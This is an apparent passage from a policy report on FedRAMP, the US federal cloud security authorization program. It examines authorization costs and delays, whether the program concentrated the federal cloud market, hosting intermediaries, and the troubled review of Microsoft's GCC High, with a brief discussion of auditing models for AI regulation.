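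Auditing depends on agreed standards and independent auditors. New York City twice delayed enforcing its law on audits of hiring software after receiving many questions about what the audits required. The hiring company Pymetrics, which lobbied for the law, framed the questions for its own supposedly neutral audit. FedRAMP has an agreed set of controls, but its providers also choose and pay their assessors.

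The Stanford group recommended that the government collect reports of harmful incidents and have a public body oversee private auditors. It modeled this body on the board that has inspected the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. Research suggests that the board's inspections improved audits, though the board still expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. The group opposed creating a single new AI regulator because existing agencies know their own sectors and the government struggles to hire AI experts.

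### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute turns on facts that the cloud record can at least partly supply.

| Question | What critics expect | What defenders expect | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | Small vendors pay far more relative to sales, and many never apply | Separate agency reviews would cost vendors more in total | Costs by size of firm, compared with the cost of separate reviews |
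| Did certification concentrate the market? | Few newcomers get in, and leaders gain more in the federal market than outside it | Newcomers keep arriving, and the leaders' federal growth matches their growth elsewhere | New vendors by size, and market shares in both markets |
| Did security improve? | Reviews produce documents while faulty services stay in use | Reviewers find serious faults, and vendors fix them | Faults found and fixed, breaches, and services removed |
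| Do reforms work? | Costs and queues return in another form, or standards fall | More small firms enter, and reviews still catch faults | Entry, delay and faults found before and after each change |
| Is AI similar enough? | A license would close the whole market, and nobody can test general-purpose models well | A threshold would spare small developers, and testing can improve | Which developers a rule covers, and how well its tests predict harm |

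## What authorization costs and how long it takes

Economists call a burden regressive if it takes a larger share of a small firm's resources than of a large one's. How regressive FedRAMP is depends on what providers of different sizes pay, and nobody has good data on that. The best source is *Cloud Security*, a January 2024 GAO study that Congress ordered partly to find out what small providers pay.

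### What providers and agencies told GAO

GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 providers, three of which were small businesses. It picked eight of the providers at random from those that had gained or renewed an authorization between 2020 and 2022, and added five that agencies used most. The sample therefore included only providers that had succeeded, and excluded companies that gave up after spending heavily or never applied because of the likely cost.

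Eight providers, including all three small businesses, gave cost estimates from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Two others did not answer, and three had no cost data. GAO did not verify the estimates, but they average about $1.55 million, so the $2 million in the earlier break-even example is plausible.

The estimates aren't comparable because the providers counted different things. All eight included the assessor's fee, but four left out labor and contractors. One provider's $367,000 estimate covered only its assessor's fee, while a small business's $3 million estimate also covered labor, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. The first provider could have spent millions on engineering without reporting it, so the small business did not necessarily pay eight times as much.

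Only three providers included the cost of updating their infrastructure, and two of those were small businesses. Averaging costs by firm size would therefore probably make authorization look more expensive for small firms than it was.

All three small businesses in GAO's sample said that changing their services to meet the requirements was costly and slow, as did five of the eight larger firms that answered. Two of the three small businesses had trouble finding an agency sponsor, compared with two of the eight larger firms. Small businesses reported both problems at higher rates, as critics would expect, but three companies are far too few to establish a pattern, and GAO warned against generalizing from its sample.

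Sponsoring agencies also incur costs, because their staff review the provider's documents and work through the problems. Five of the six agencies estimated these costs, for 59 services in all.

| Sponsoring agency | Services with an estimate | Estimated cost per service | How the agency estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | $380,000 on average | Average staff time and pay |
| Health and Human Services | 18 | $69,000 on average for 16 services, $16,000 for the other two | Average staff time and pay |
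| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 | Separate estimate for each service, including yearly reviews and approval of the agency's own connected systems |
| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 | Project and budget records, including approval of the agency's own connected systems |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | $18,000 on average | Average staff time and pay |

Most of the estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000. The Labor Department did not track its costs, and two other agencies had no figures for another 23 services. Veterans Affairs put its cost at more than five times the main figure from Health and Human Services, although both used the same method and were doing nominally the same job.

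These costs affect competition because an agency bears them whether the vendor is large or small. Providers told GAO that some agencies wanted their products but declined to sponsor them because sponsorship would have required hiring staff or contractors. This expense gives officials one more reason to favor vendors they already know.

Agencies also struggled to budget for authorization because nobody could estimate its cost. According to MeriTalk, David Hinchman, the GAO director responsible for the study, told a workshop in September 2024 that this could be a "huge" obstacle when an agency asked its finance chief for the money. In July 2024, OMB told agencies to report what they spend on FedRAMP authorizations, and GAO has since marked its related recommendation as implemented. The instruction applies to agencies, so providers' costs remain as unclear as before.

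### Which costs grow with the size of the firm

Most other published figures come from companies that sell compliance services. Elevate's *FedRAMP Certification Cost 2026*, from a consultancy, gives these ranges:

- $50,000 to more than $400,000 for the assessor;
- $100,000 to more than $500,000 for advisers;
- $10,000 to more than $100,000 for engineering;
- $50,000 to more than $100,000 a year for monitoring.

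The upper figures for the first three add up to $1 million, but Elevate says the total can exceed $2 million, so its breakdown does not explain the most expensive projects. The engineering range looks low next to what providers told GAO. Knox Systems says in *What Does FedRAMP Actually Cost?* (2026) that the commonly quoted range of $500,000 to $3 million is incomplete because "every source quotes a different slice". Knox is Denisenko's company and gains when the ordinary route looks expensive. Vanta, which sells compliance software, calls the estimates in its *FedRAMP requirements* "directional only".

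The dollar amounts are too unreliable to show who pays more, but we can work out what drives each part of the cost.

**Engineering** cost depends mainly on how far the product is from meeting federal requirements. Several providers told GAO that they had to rework infrastructure they had built for commercial customers. Two had to change their encryption to meet a federal standard, and four had to run tools such as vulnerability scanning twice, once for commercial customers and once for the government. FedRAMP (2025) admitted in a September blog post that its requirements had effectively forced companies to build separate government versions, which were more expensive and worse than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a government version. Providers incur much of the cost of a separate version before any agency uses it, so a provider with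 two agency customers pays nearly as much as one with fifty.

**Documentation** requirements depend on the impact level, which sets the number of controls a provider must describe. A company with 40 employees has to describe the same controls as one with 40,000 at the same impact level. The larger company's system is usually more complicated, so its descriptions are longer, but it can keep specialists on staff and reuse their work for its next product. One provider told GAO that it had to write entirely new security documentation because FedRAMP required its own templates.

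**The assessor's fee** grows with the size of the system. Lazarus Alliance's *2026 FedRAMP Assessment* describes 12 assessments by the firm, which covered about 85 system components on average, with wide variation. Large providers therefore pay more in total, but they can spread the fee over more products. Marketplace entries for some certified offerings list more than ten services, according to FedRAMP's log of website changes (2026). The choice of assessor can also affect costs. Two providers told GAO that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one said a strict reading could add significantly to its costs.

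**Yearly upkeep** is the least regressive cost because part of it rises with federal sales. According to FedRAMP's 2025 post, agencies had made providers prepare custom reports, and a provider with more agency customers gets more of these requests. But every provider must complete the monthly scans and annual assessment, however few customers it has. For a service at the Low impact level, Elevate puts total yearly expenses at $100,000 to $200,000, which a provider with one small contract might not recover.

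### How long authorization takes

In December 2023 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, complained that FedRAMP often took 12 to 18 months to review a new product. Denisenko gave the same range in 2026 for the traditional process. The alliance added that a significant change to an authorized service took another 4 to 12 months to approve, so established providers faced delays too.

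By late 2024 the wait had grown, or people had begun to measure more of it. According to FedRAMP's 2025 post, final authorization at that time was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A new service could expect the whole process to take two to three years if it found a sponsor. The same post celebrates improvements made by FedRAMP's new leaders, so they had a reason to describe the program they took over in the worst light. But members of Congress from both parties were complaining about the program in 2024, and the trade group had complained even earlier.

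GSA (2025) announced in August that it had cut the average time for authorizations from more than a year to about five weeks. By the end of September, FedRAMP was reporting less than 30 days. Getting approved takes a company longer than this, because both figures cover only FedRAMP's final review, counted from when it receives the finished package. By then the provider has already adapted its product, found a sponsor, written the documents, paid for the assessment and satisfied the sponsoring agency.

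| Stage | Reported time | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the service and writing the documents | No reliable figure | Varies with the product |
| Finding a sponsor | No reliable figure | Some providers never find one |
| Assessor's tests and draft report | 42 business days (median) | One assessor's 12 completed jobs |
| Sponsoring agency's review | No reliable figure | Varies by agency |
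| FedRAMP's final review | More than a year in late 2024, under 30 days by September 2025 | FedRAMP's own figures |
| Whole process for a newcomer | Two to three years in late 2024 | FedRAMP's expectation, not a measured average |

The assessor's part alone takes about eight weeks by Lazarus Alliance's count, twice as long as FedRAMP's final review now does.

It is too early to say how long the 20x route takes. Perplexity completed it at Class C about four months after FedRAMP opened it to providers in general. By then, according to Will, nearly 100 other products had started. Their results will be better evidence than one company's success.

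### Why newcomers wait longer

In *Outpaced*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Carroll (2026) tried to find out which steps take the most time when an agency grants an authority to operate. Carroll searched public and internal government records but found no benchmarks for how long approvals take, either for the whole process or for any single stage. The report therefore relies on official documents, congressional testimony and interviews with people who have been through the process.

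Honest estimates of how long authorization takes can conflict, partly because people start counting at different points. The manager of a government program counts from the day the contract is signed. The official who grants the authority counts from the day a complete package arrives, as FedRAMP does for its 30-day figure. A contractor may count from the day it learns what the official wants, months after the contract began.

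Carroll argues that a company seeking its first approval spends a disproportionate share of its time on the early steps. It must find an official with the authority and staff to take it on, get access to the right portals, and learn which requirements that official cares about. The very fast approvals, such as one "in a day", come from programs that have already done all this and built tools that produce the evidence automatically. Reforms that speed up the later steps therefore help companies already inside the system more than they help newcomers.

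Officials also have reasons to prefer suppliers they know. Established programs with stable funding and existing relationships tend to get their attention first. Officials are accountable for data breaches but until recently were not accountable for delays, so asking for another document was always safer. Congress has since required the military to set deadlines for approvals and to justify delays in writing.

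Carroll offers little evidence for how the time divides between stages. The report's chart of the stages is explicitly notional, and its main number comes from one cybersecurity firm's internal survey. The firm's 20 projects took up to 36 months, and more than half of them lost time waiting for credentials or access to portals. Most of Carroll's examples are also military, where individual officials set their own expectations and often don't give contractors access to them. FedRAMP publishes its controls and templates, so a cloud provider has to guess less, although at least one assessor has complained that some requirements appear only at the end. The difficulty of finding a sponsor is more similar in the two settings. Officials from five of the six agencies in GAO's study said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service.

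If Carroll is right about the early steps, a faster final review does not narrow the gap between newcomers and established providers. Suppose, for illustration, that an established provider needs 6 months to prepare a second product and a newcomer needs 15 months to prepare its first. When the final review took 15 months, they would have waited 21 and 30 months in total. With a one-month review, they would wait 7 and 16. Both save 14 months, which is a large benefit for a start-up short of cash. But the newcomer still arrives nine months later, and its wait is now more than twice the established provider's, up from less than one and a half times.

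### The cost data FedRAMP decided not to collect

The 2022 Act requires FedRAMP to regularly review assessment costs. Providers negotiate these fees privately with their assessors, so FedRAMP does not see them. FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, a proposal from January 13, 2026, would have required each provider to report the cost of its first assessment, the hours the assessor worked, and the start and end dates, then similar figures for later assessments. Providers with the older kind of approval would also have had to report their past costs, which they could estimate.

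FedRAMP would have refused any provider that withheld the figures from its first application and made it wait three months before trying again. A provider that already held an approval would have had three months to comply before losing it for at least six months. FedRAMP promised not to reveal what any company had paid unless the law required it.

On February 18, FedRAMP withdrew the plan. FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026) describes 48 comments from 30 commenters. Their main objection was that the fees were confidential business information and had no bearing on whether a service was secure. Some warned that companies might falsify their figures. Others argued that systems differ so much in scope and complexity that one provider's cost is no guide to another's. FedRAMP agreed that the requirement was unreasonable and said it would have to rely on the limited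 public information available. It could reopen the question only with a new round of public comment.

The comparability objection is the weakest of these. FedRAMP would have known the hours worked and the impact level, and it already receives a full description of each system. With a few hundred providers, it could have compared small and large companies with similar systems, which GAO's eight estimates do not allow. But the data would have covered only the assessor's fee, not engineering or staff time, which may be the larger costs for a new provider.

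A week later, FedRAMP also dropped a plan to show prices for cloud services, assessors and advisers on the Marketplace. Nearly all the agencies had welcomed the idea, but nearly all the industry commenters had raised concerns, according to the notice of the decision (FedRAMP, 2026). Keeping prices private probably hurts newcomers most, because a first-time applicant has little to compare a quote with, while a company that has paid for five assessments knows when one is too high.

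As a result, FedRAMP can't tell whether its new process has made assessments cheaper, and researchers can't tell whether small firms pay more than large ones for the same work. Nobody has counted the companies that gave up seeking authorization.

### How strong the case for a regressive burden is

Despite their flaws, GAO's numbers suggest that authorization takes proportionally more of a small business's resources, as the small businesses that FedRAMP interviewed in 2018 said. A company with sales of $35.5 million a year, the upper limit in FedRAMP's definition of a small business, would spend about 0.85% of a year's sales on authorization if it paid $300,000, the lowest estimate GAO received. If it paid $3 million, as one small business in the study did, the share would be about 8.5%. A company that paid $3.7 million, the highest estimate, would spend less than 0.85% if its sales were above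 roughly $440 million, and the largest cloud companies sell many times that amount.

More complete estimates could change these figures, but probably not enough to reverse the result. If a large provider's true cost were $20 million, five times the highest estimate, it would still be less than 0.85% of the provider's sales once those sales passed about $2.4 billion. The burden would stop being regressive only if a company with 1,000 times the sales spent about 1,000 times as much on authorization, and the record contains no evidence of costs that high.

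The break-even formula, however, uses the revenue a company expects from federal customers, so cost as a share of total sales is not the best measure of entrenchment. A small firm that sells mainly to agencies might recover its costs sooner than a large firm whose product interests only one office. Small firms may also have simpler products that cost less to assess. GAO did not collect federal revenue for each provider, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often small firms recover their costs sooner.

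The burden is therefore almost certainly heavier for small companies relative to their overall size, and probably relative to their federal sales, but nobody has measured how much heavier. The evidence that newcomers are at a disadvantage is somewhat stronger, because it doesn't depend on the cost estimates. A first-time applicant of any size has to find a sponsor and rework its product before it can sell anything, though a large company can better afford to wait.

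## Whether authorization concentrated the federal cloud market

If authorization burdens newcomers more than established firms, the effect could appear in the number of approved services, how agencies spread their use among those services, or how federal spending is divided among sellers. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, FedRAMP could approve hundreds of sellers while three of them took most of the revenue.

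### The number of approved services

FedRAMP (2020) counted just over 180 approved products in May 2020. GAO counted 300 in April 2023, with 92 more in progress. FedRAMP reported that only a little over 350 services had been authorized by October 2024, after 13 years. The list has since grown by roughly 100 a year, compared with about 40 a year between 2020 and 2023. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* put it at 502 in May 2026, and FedRAMP's website showed 559 in November, of which 39 came through 20x.

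Part of the jump came from clearing a backlog. Nearly 90 services were awaiting final approval when fiscal year 2025 began, and their providers had decided to enter the market and paid much of the cost long before. FedRAMP completed 131 approvals of the older kind that year and 13 in the 20x pilot. Adding those 144 to the earlier 350 gives nearly 500 by September 2025, yet the total was only 502 the following May. Approvals may have slowed sharply, partly because of the government shutdown that autumn, or services may have left the list almost as fast as others joined it. The published totals do not distinguish between these explanations. Departures would matter because a rising total can hide the failure of small firms that gain approval, win one contract and then give up.

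The number of services also overstates the number of firms, since Adobe alone had at least eight listings in the spring of 2026. But young companies are joining too. In the 30 days before mid-November, FedRAMP added the AI start-ups Cursor, Factory and Legora to its site, alongside Moody's and Thomson Reuters, though the list of additions may mix services at different stages.

The figures for small businesses are old. FedRAMP reported in January 2018 that they made up 30% of its providers. Soon afterwards, HSToday, a homeland security news site, quoted a GSA official named Cheriyan as saying that about a third of the projects in the pipeline were with small businesses. The two figures suggest that small firms made up about the same share of applicants as of authorized providers, but both predate the worst delays. *Require FedRAMP to Track More Granular Metrics* (2020), from the Information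 Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to make FedRAMP publish approval times by vendor size, to ensure that the program was not a barrier to competition for providers of any size. By March 2023 the program's leaders were talking about how to "open the aperture" for small firms, according to Route Fifty's *FedRAMP, StateRAMP cultivate small biz providers* (2023).

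### How agencies spread their use

The "authorizations" that the FedRAMP Marketplace shows for each service are letters from individual agencies, mostly ATOs, not approvals by FedRAMP. In spring 2026, FedRAMP listed 648 services at all stages, with about 3,195 letters among them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 15% of these letters.

That is a modest share for three of the largest companies in the world, and some specialists also did very well. OPEXUS, which sells case-management software, had 47 ATOs, and Intelliworx, a workflow product, had 32. Google's main cloud platform had 27, and a federal human resources system from Economic Systems had 22. A vendor that knows one government task well can evidently reach dozens of agencies.

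Of the 515 services with any ATO, 227 had exactly one. Some of them were new and may add customers, but until they do, one agency's contract has to cover the whole cost of approval.

Agencies also differ widely in how many cloud authorizations they use. According to GAO, six of the 24 major agencies each used 100 or more in April 2023, while 13 used fewer than 50. Nearly two thirds of the 1,478 authorizations in use covered only finished software, so counting authorizations mostly measures the market for applications, where small firms have the best chance of competing.

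### What the approved software runs on

A company that sells finished software usually rents the servers the software runs on. If FedRAMP has already approved the cloud those servers belong to, the company can rely on that review for controls such as data center guards and the destruction of old disks, and has to document and test only its own part. Security staff call this inheriting controls. It saves a small vendor a great deal of work and gives it a strong reason to rent from an approved cloud.

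The Marketplace used to list a second figure, called reuse, that showed how far this went. Ignyte, which sells compliance software, describes it as the number of times a service's security documents have been used for additional authorizations. For most applications, the figure was one less than the number of ATOs, as it would be if every agency after the first counted as a reuse. It was much higher for components that other products are built from.

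| Service | What it does | ATOs | Reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS GovCloud | Amazon's infrastructure for government | 83 | 1,158 |
| AWS US East/West | Amazon's ordinary US infrastructure | 105 | 1,099 |
| Azure Commercial Cloud | Microsoft's ordinary infrastructure | 87 | 580 |
| Okta IDaaS Regulated Cloud | Logins | 39 | 656 |
| Sumo Logic | Log analysis | 3 | 102 |
| LaunchDarkly | Switching software features on and off | 1 | 36 |
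| OPEXUS eCase | Case management | 47 | 46 |

LaunchDarkly had one agency customer but 36 reuses, presumably from agencies that had approved another product containing LaunchDarkly. If so, about 4,280 of Amazon, Microsoft and Google's 4,755 reuses came indirectly, through other companies' products. The three firms had 41% of all reuses and close to half of the indirect ones.

This is the best available measure of dependence on them, but it does not give the number of services that run on each cloud. AWS GovCloud's reuses outnumbered all the listings on the site, so the figure must count agencies' uses rather than products. Since November 2, product pages have listed the outside resources each service uses (FedRAMP, 2026), so the services on each cloud could now be counted by going through the pages.

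Other infrastructure providers are far behind the main Amazon, Azure and Google clouds, which had 370 ATOs and 3,721 reuses between them. Oracle's government infrastructure had 18 ATOs and 47 reuses, and IBM Cloud for Government had 4 and 14. The lead also seems to have grown through the products built on top of the main clouds. When Ignyte described the Marketplace earlier, Microsoft's Office 365 had 95 ATOs and 273 reuses. By the spring of 2026 its successor listing had the same number of ATOs but 420 reuses, and GovCloud had gone from 858 reuses to 1,158.

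FedRAMP's rules probably make this dependence harder to undo. Databricks, a data company, had separate listings for its product on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's ordinary infrastructure and Azure. Its competitor Snowflake also had three listings. If each listing means another assessment, a vendor moving to a cheaper cloud must pay for certification again. A large software company can afford to be on three clouds, while a small one will pick a single cloud and stay there.

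Okta and Qualys, a security company, also had hundreds of reuses, so the advantage extends beyond the largest companies. The newer rules may weaken the incentive to use approved suppliers, because they clarify how a provider can use outside services that FedRAMP has not certified. Product pages now list such services separately.

Coalfire, an assessment firm, says it is associated with 5,950 of 11,738 reuses, or 50.7%, more than the next two assessors combined. But an assessor with a few heavily used clients would have a large share of reuses even if it did a small share of the assessment work. GovCloud alone would account for about a tenth of the total.

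### Versions built only for the government

Nearly all the services that FedRAMP approved in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 were separate government versions. A separate version costs money to build, and it also needs its own servers, releases and staff every year. If running it costs $0.5 million a year, the earlier break-even model shows that the revenue a first contract must bring in rises by about $0.71 million a year for every company, from $2.62 million to $3.33 million for the newcomer. A company that already runs a government version for other agencies pays almost nothing extra to serve one more. This running cost probably favors companies with many federal customers more than any other burden on record does, because it recurs every year.

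The largest providers could often avoid the choice. Amazon and Microsoft have approval for both their ordinary infrastructure and a government version. Google's main listings are for its ordinary cloud platform and office software. Slack's ordinary product had 418 reuses, while GovSlack, its government version, had 41. The companies best able to afford two products were therefore also among those that could get their ordinary product approved.

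FedRAMP 20x was partly meant to end the practice of keeping separate government versions of commercial products, and some of its listings, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, carry the commercial product's name. But Vanta had two 20x listings, one of them called Vanta Government Cloud. If other companies also keep separate versions under 20x, FedRAMP's older requirements were not the only reason for them.

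### Renting an approved environment

A small vendor can also avoid much of the work by moving its software into an environment that another company has already taken through FedRAMP. Knox Systems, Second Front and Project Hosts sell this service, as does Palantir under the name FedStart. The host runs the servers and much of the security monitoring, and the vendor supplies the application.

The hosts advertise faster authorization. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP Marketplace Explained* gives about 90 days for its route, against 12 to 36 months and "millions" for a vendor that goes through an agency. This is a sales comparison, and it may overstate how long the agency process takes, since Denisenko, Knox's own chief executive, gave 12 to 18 months for the traditional process in June 2026. At least one vendor has reported a quick result. Edwards (2026), in *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization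 for AI-Driven Tech*, relays a statement by Vannevar, which makes AI software for national security, that it got approval at the High level within months through Knox.

Hosting costs are harder to establish because the Marketplace shows no prices and a vendor has to ask each host for a quote. The effect on competition depends heavily on these prices. In an illustrative case, a host charges $0.2 million to set up and then takes 25% of the vendor's federal revenue, the vendor has no other certification costs, and the other numbers are those of the break-even model. A newcomer with a 30% chance of winning would then break even on a contract worth about $0.3 million a year instead of $2.62 million. That would open the market to firms for which applying made no financial sense before.

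Under the same terms, hosting would cost the vendor more over five years than its own certificate once its federal revenue passed about $3.4 million a year. The certificate would cost $4.5 million over that period, including upfront costs and upkeep. The vendor would then want to leave its host, but it would have to go through the full review and probably ask its agencies to approve the service again. The host knows this when it sets the renewal price. So hosting can lower the cost of entry and still make growth more expensive, and how much more expensive depends on how many hosts compete.

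Hosting is still a small part of the market. In the spring of 2026, FedRAMP showed seven ATOs for Knox's two listings and three for Second Front's. Project Hosts had nine, with 46 reuses, most of which presumably came from its tenants' customers. Palantir's two listings had 24 ATOs, but many of those must be for its own software. Palantir may also compete with the companies it hosts for contracts, which could give it a reason to treat some tenants worse than others.

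Hosting also does not reduce dependence on the big clouds. Project Hosts sells one environment on Amazon's infrastructure and another on Microsoft's, as the names of its listings show. A start-up that rents from Project Hosts therefore indirectly pays Amazon or Microsoft.

### Where the money goes

ATO counts are a poor guide to revenue, because a department that runs its main systems on Amazon's cloud counts the same as one that buys a survey tool. The most recent spending figure comes from GovWin, a market-research service owned by the software company Deltek. GovWin's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* identified $4.4 billion in cloud spending with small businesses in fiscal year 2025. Small firms do best in finished software, which is easier and cheaper for them to provide than computing power, but GovWin warns that software licenses tend to be short, so the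 income is less secure.

The $4.4 billion is an amount, not a share, so it doesn't show whether small firms are gaining or losing ground. It also probably overstates what small cloud providers earn, because contract records generally name the company that signed the contract, and agencies buy much of their technology through resellers. A small reseller's sale of a large company's software would count as small-business spending. Carahsoft, a large reseller, says in a press release (*Carahsoft Partners Achieve Significant FedRAMP Milestones in 2025*, National Law Review) that its vendors account for more than half of the authorized services. Federal revenue for each provider, before and after approval, would be far more useful, but no public source gives it.

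### Whether certification is the cause

The commercial market, which does not require FedRAMP authorization, is concentrated too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to industry estimates. Their share among American companies is presumably higher, since the worldwide figure includes China, where they sell little.

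The three lead the federal infrastructure market by far more than that when measured by number of ATOs, but spending and ATOs measure different things, so we can't infer a causal effect from the difference. Checking whether the leaders gained share faster with agencies than with private customers would require yearly revenue figures for both markets, which are not public. The remaining question is which other causes could have produced the same pattern.

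Scale is the most obvious cause of concentration. Data centers and the software that runs them cost billions, and a provider that spreads the expense over millions of customers can charge each one less. Timing probably contributed too. Amazon's ordinary US infrastructure was approved in May 2013, less than a year after FedRAMP began operating, and FedRAMP now lists authorization letters for it from 107 agencies. Amazon was already the leading commercial provider by then, so some of those agencies would surely have chosen it anyway.

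Price and purchasing policy also favor large suppliers. TechRadar's *The US Government is signing a whole load of cloud computing contracts* describes a push to buy for the whole government through GSA, and the steep discounts technology companies have offered in return. Amazon offered $1 billion in credit toward its cloud services, which is more than a fifth of GovWin's yearly figure for small businesses, though agencies need not use the credit in one year. Even a certified small competitor cannot match such an offer.

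License terms can have the same effect. GAO has reported on restrictive software licenses, which can make it expensive for an agency to run a program it already owns on a rival's cloud. An agency that depends on Microsoft's software may therefore choose Azure even if another approved cloud is cheaper or better. Bundling works similarly, because an agency that already pays for an office suite may get security tools with it at little extra cost.

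Here certification may add to the effect. When one approval covers a whole bundle, the agency avoids a separate security review for each rival product it might have bought instead. The license or the bundle comes first, and the review requirement makes it harder to refuse.

Contracting rules keep newcomers away as well. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them about selling to the Defense Department. The firms found the department an attractive customer, but Bowne, a military lawyer, concluded that its contract law and buying practices were among the most significant obstacles. The thesis covers defense rather than civilian cloud services and does not compare contract law with security review. Still, it gives reason to doubt that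 every start-up missing from the Marketplace stayed away because of FedRAMP.

FedRAMP probably did not create the leaders' position, since they would probably dominate federal infrastructure without it, as they do elsewhere. It more likely strengthened their position, because the review itself gives rise to inherited controls, separate listings for each cloud and government-only versions, all of which favor companies that are already authorized. For applications, the evidence is mixed. The number of services is growing and specialists have won many agencies, but nearly half of the services in use are used by only one agency.

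The reforms could help to separate these causes. If the three largest clouds kept the same share of new products after FedRAMP relaxed its requirements, scale and price would look like the main reasons. The old rules would look more responsible if that share fell. But on July 17, 2026, FedRAMP removed the reuse figures from the public Marketplace, and they were one of the best tools outsiders had for checking. The Marketplace still shows each service's number of ATOs, but a tool like LaunchDarkly, with one agency and 36 reuses, now looks almost unused. FedRAMP still tracks the figures internally, according to its guide *What's New with the FedRAMP Marketplace*.

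## What security the reviews bought

The costs and delays would be easier to justify if authorization made federal data safer. Reviewers could find weaknesses before agencies put data into a service, and common controls could improve security at the weakest vendors. A central office could also warn all providers of a new threat at once and collect incident reports. If these measures worked, agencies would suffer fewer breaches.

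FedRAMP has published numbers on how well its warnings reach providers. There appears to be no public count of the faults its reviewers find or of the breaches approved services suffer, so most of the evidence on both comes from individual cases. The most detailed case is a Microsoft product that took more than four years to get through review.

### The GCC High review

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software, including email and Teams, for agencies and contractors that handle sensitive data. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), published by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, investigates GCC High's approval. It relies on internal documents and interviews with people involved, several of them unnamed.

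The Justice Department authorized GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after Microsoft's assessor had evaluated it, and soon deployed it across the department. The Marketplace then listed GCC High as "in process", which helped Microsoft sell it. In April the package reached FedRAMP for the final check, which should have been short because two parties had already applied the same requirements. But GAO had been finding that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP's staff had begun to examine packages more closely.

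The reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Federal rules require encryption in transit, and without the diagrams nobody outside Microsoft could check that GCC High complied. Microsoft said that drawing them for every service was too hard, so the reviewers asked for diagrams of Exchange Online, the email service, as a first test. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption happened. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but the reviewers found that the diagrams Microsoft returned still lacked this detail, which they said Amazon and Google routinely provided. People familiar with Microsoft's technology blamed decades-old code, which even the company's engineers had struggled to map.

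In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over. His staff had held 18 technical sessions with the company and spent 480 hours on the review, or 12 weeks of work for one person. That work was spread over three and a half years, so much of the delay came from waiting for answers.

A Justice official said that John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison with FedRAMP, urged the department to "throw around our weight". Melinda Rogers, who had signed the department's authorization and was by then its chief information officer, sided with Microsoft at a meeting that December and criticized FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the GCC High decisions, and that she stands by her evaluation.

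Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the argument about diagrams and examined other evidence, but got through only Exchange Online and Teams. In those two it found problems "fundamental" to managing risk, including with how promptly Microsoft found and fixed vulnerabilities, and it reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report that listed the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

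Microsoft says that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that Microsoft shared the information in other ways, never received the 2024 findings, and has since met the conditions. Bergin called the requests a "rock fetching exercise", but when the reporters read him the 2024 findings he said they were "pretty damning". GSA told the reporters that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. The review fell short even by that standard, because the reviewers complained that they could not get the information.

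The missing diagrams do not prove that encryption was missing, and Microsoft may be right that FedRAMP was slow to define what it wanted. But Microsoft's security plan did not mention that the company used China-based engineers to service its government cloud systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department bars non-citizens from such work unless it grants a waiver. Justice officials learned about the engineers in 2025 from another ProPublica investigation, though Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. The company has since ended the practice. Foreign engineers also worked on GCC, the cheaper government version, which FedRAMP had approved at the Moderate level. Microsoft told ProPublica that US-based "digital escorts" oversaw them.

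### Why FedRAMP did not refuse

The 2024 team explained its decision in a summary: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." Other agencies had taken the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the product met federal standards. Military contractors such as Boeing had also bought it, because the Pentagon required their cloud products to meet FedRAMP's standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them.

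The conditional approval of GCC High can be defended, since it may have been the best way to get some oversight. Agencies sign their own authorizations to operate, so a refusal would not have removed GCC High from any of them. They would probably have kept using it for years without FedRAMP's conditions or its list of deficiencies.

But by approving the product, FedRAMP also gave up its main means of pressing Microsoft for the missing documents. Bergin had complained that the delay kept Microsoft from selling the product "full sail", and after December 26 the missing documents no longer held back sales.

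FedRAMP could apply more of that pressure in 2020, when the Justice Department was the main customer. As more agencies joined, it became harder for the government to refuse approval, and Microsoft had less to lose from a delay. The extra customers did not make approval any safer, since they also increased the possible harm from a breach. But switching would have placed a certain and immediate burden on agencies that could complain, while a breach might never happen. A start-up with one interested agency and reviewers asking for diagrams would have had to produce them or run out of money.

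This comes close to one sign of entrenchment, an incumbent that the government cannot replace. But FedRAMP had also approved Google's office software, so agencies had an alternative, though switching would have been expensive. This is also a single case, and agencies' dependence on Microsoft protected it more than its size did. A small vendor whose product ran one essential system might get similar treatment from the agency that needed it.

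### Who pays the assessor

FedRAMP's reviewers were meant to be a second check on the work of an independent assessor. But the provider pays the assessor and can replace it, so the assessor has a reason to be lenient. FedRAMP knew this and encouraged assessors to tell its staff confidentially about concerns they would not raise with their clients or put in an official report.

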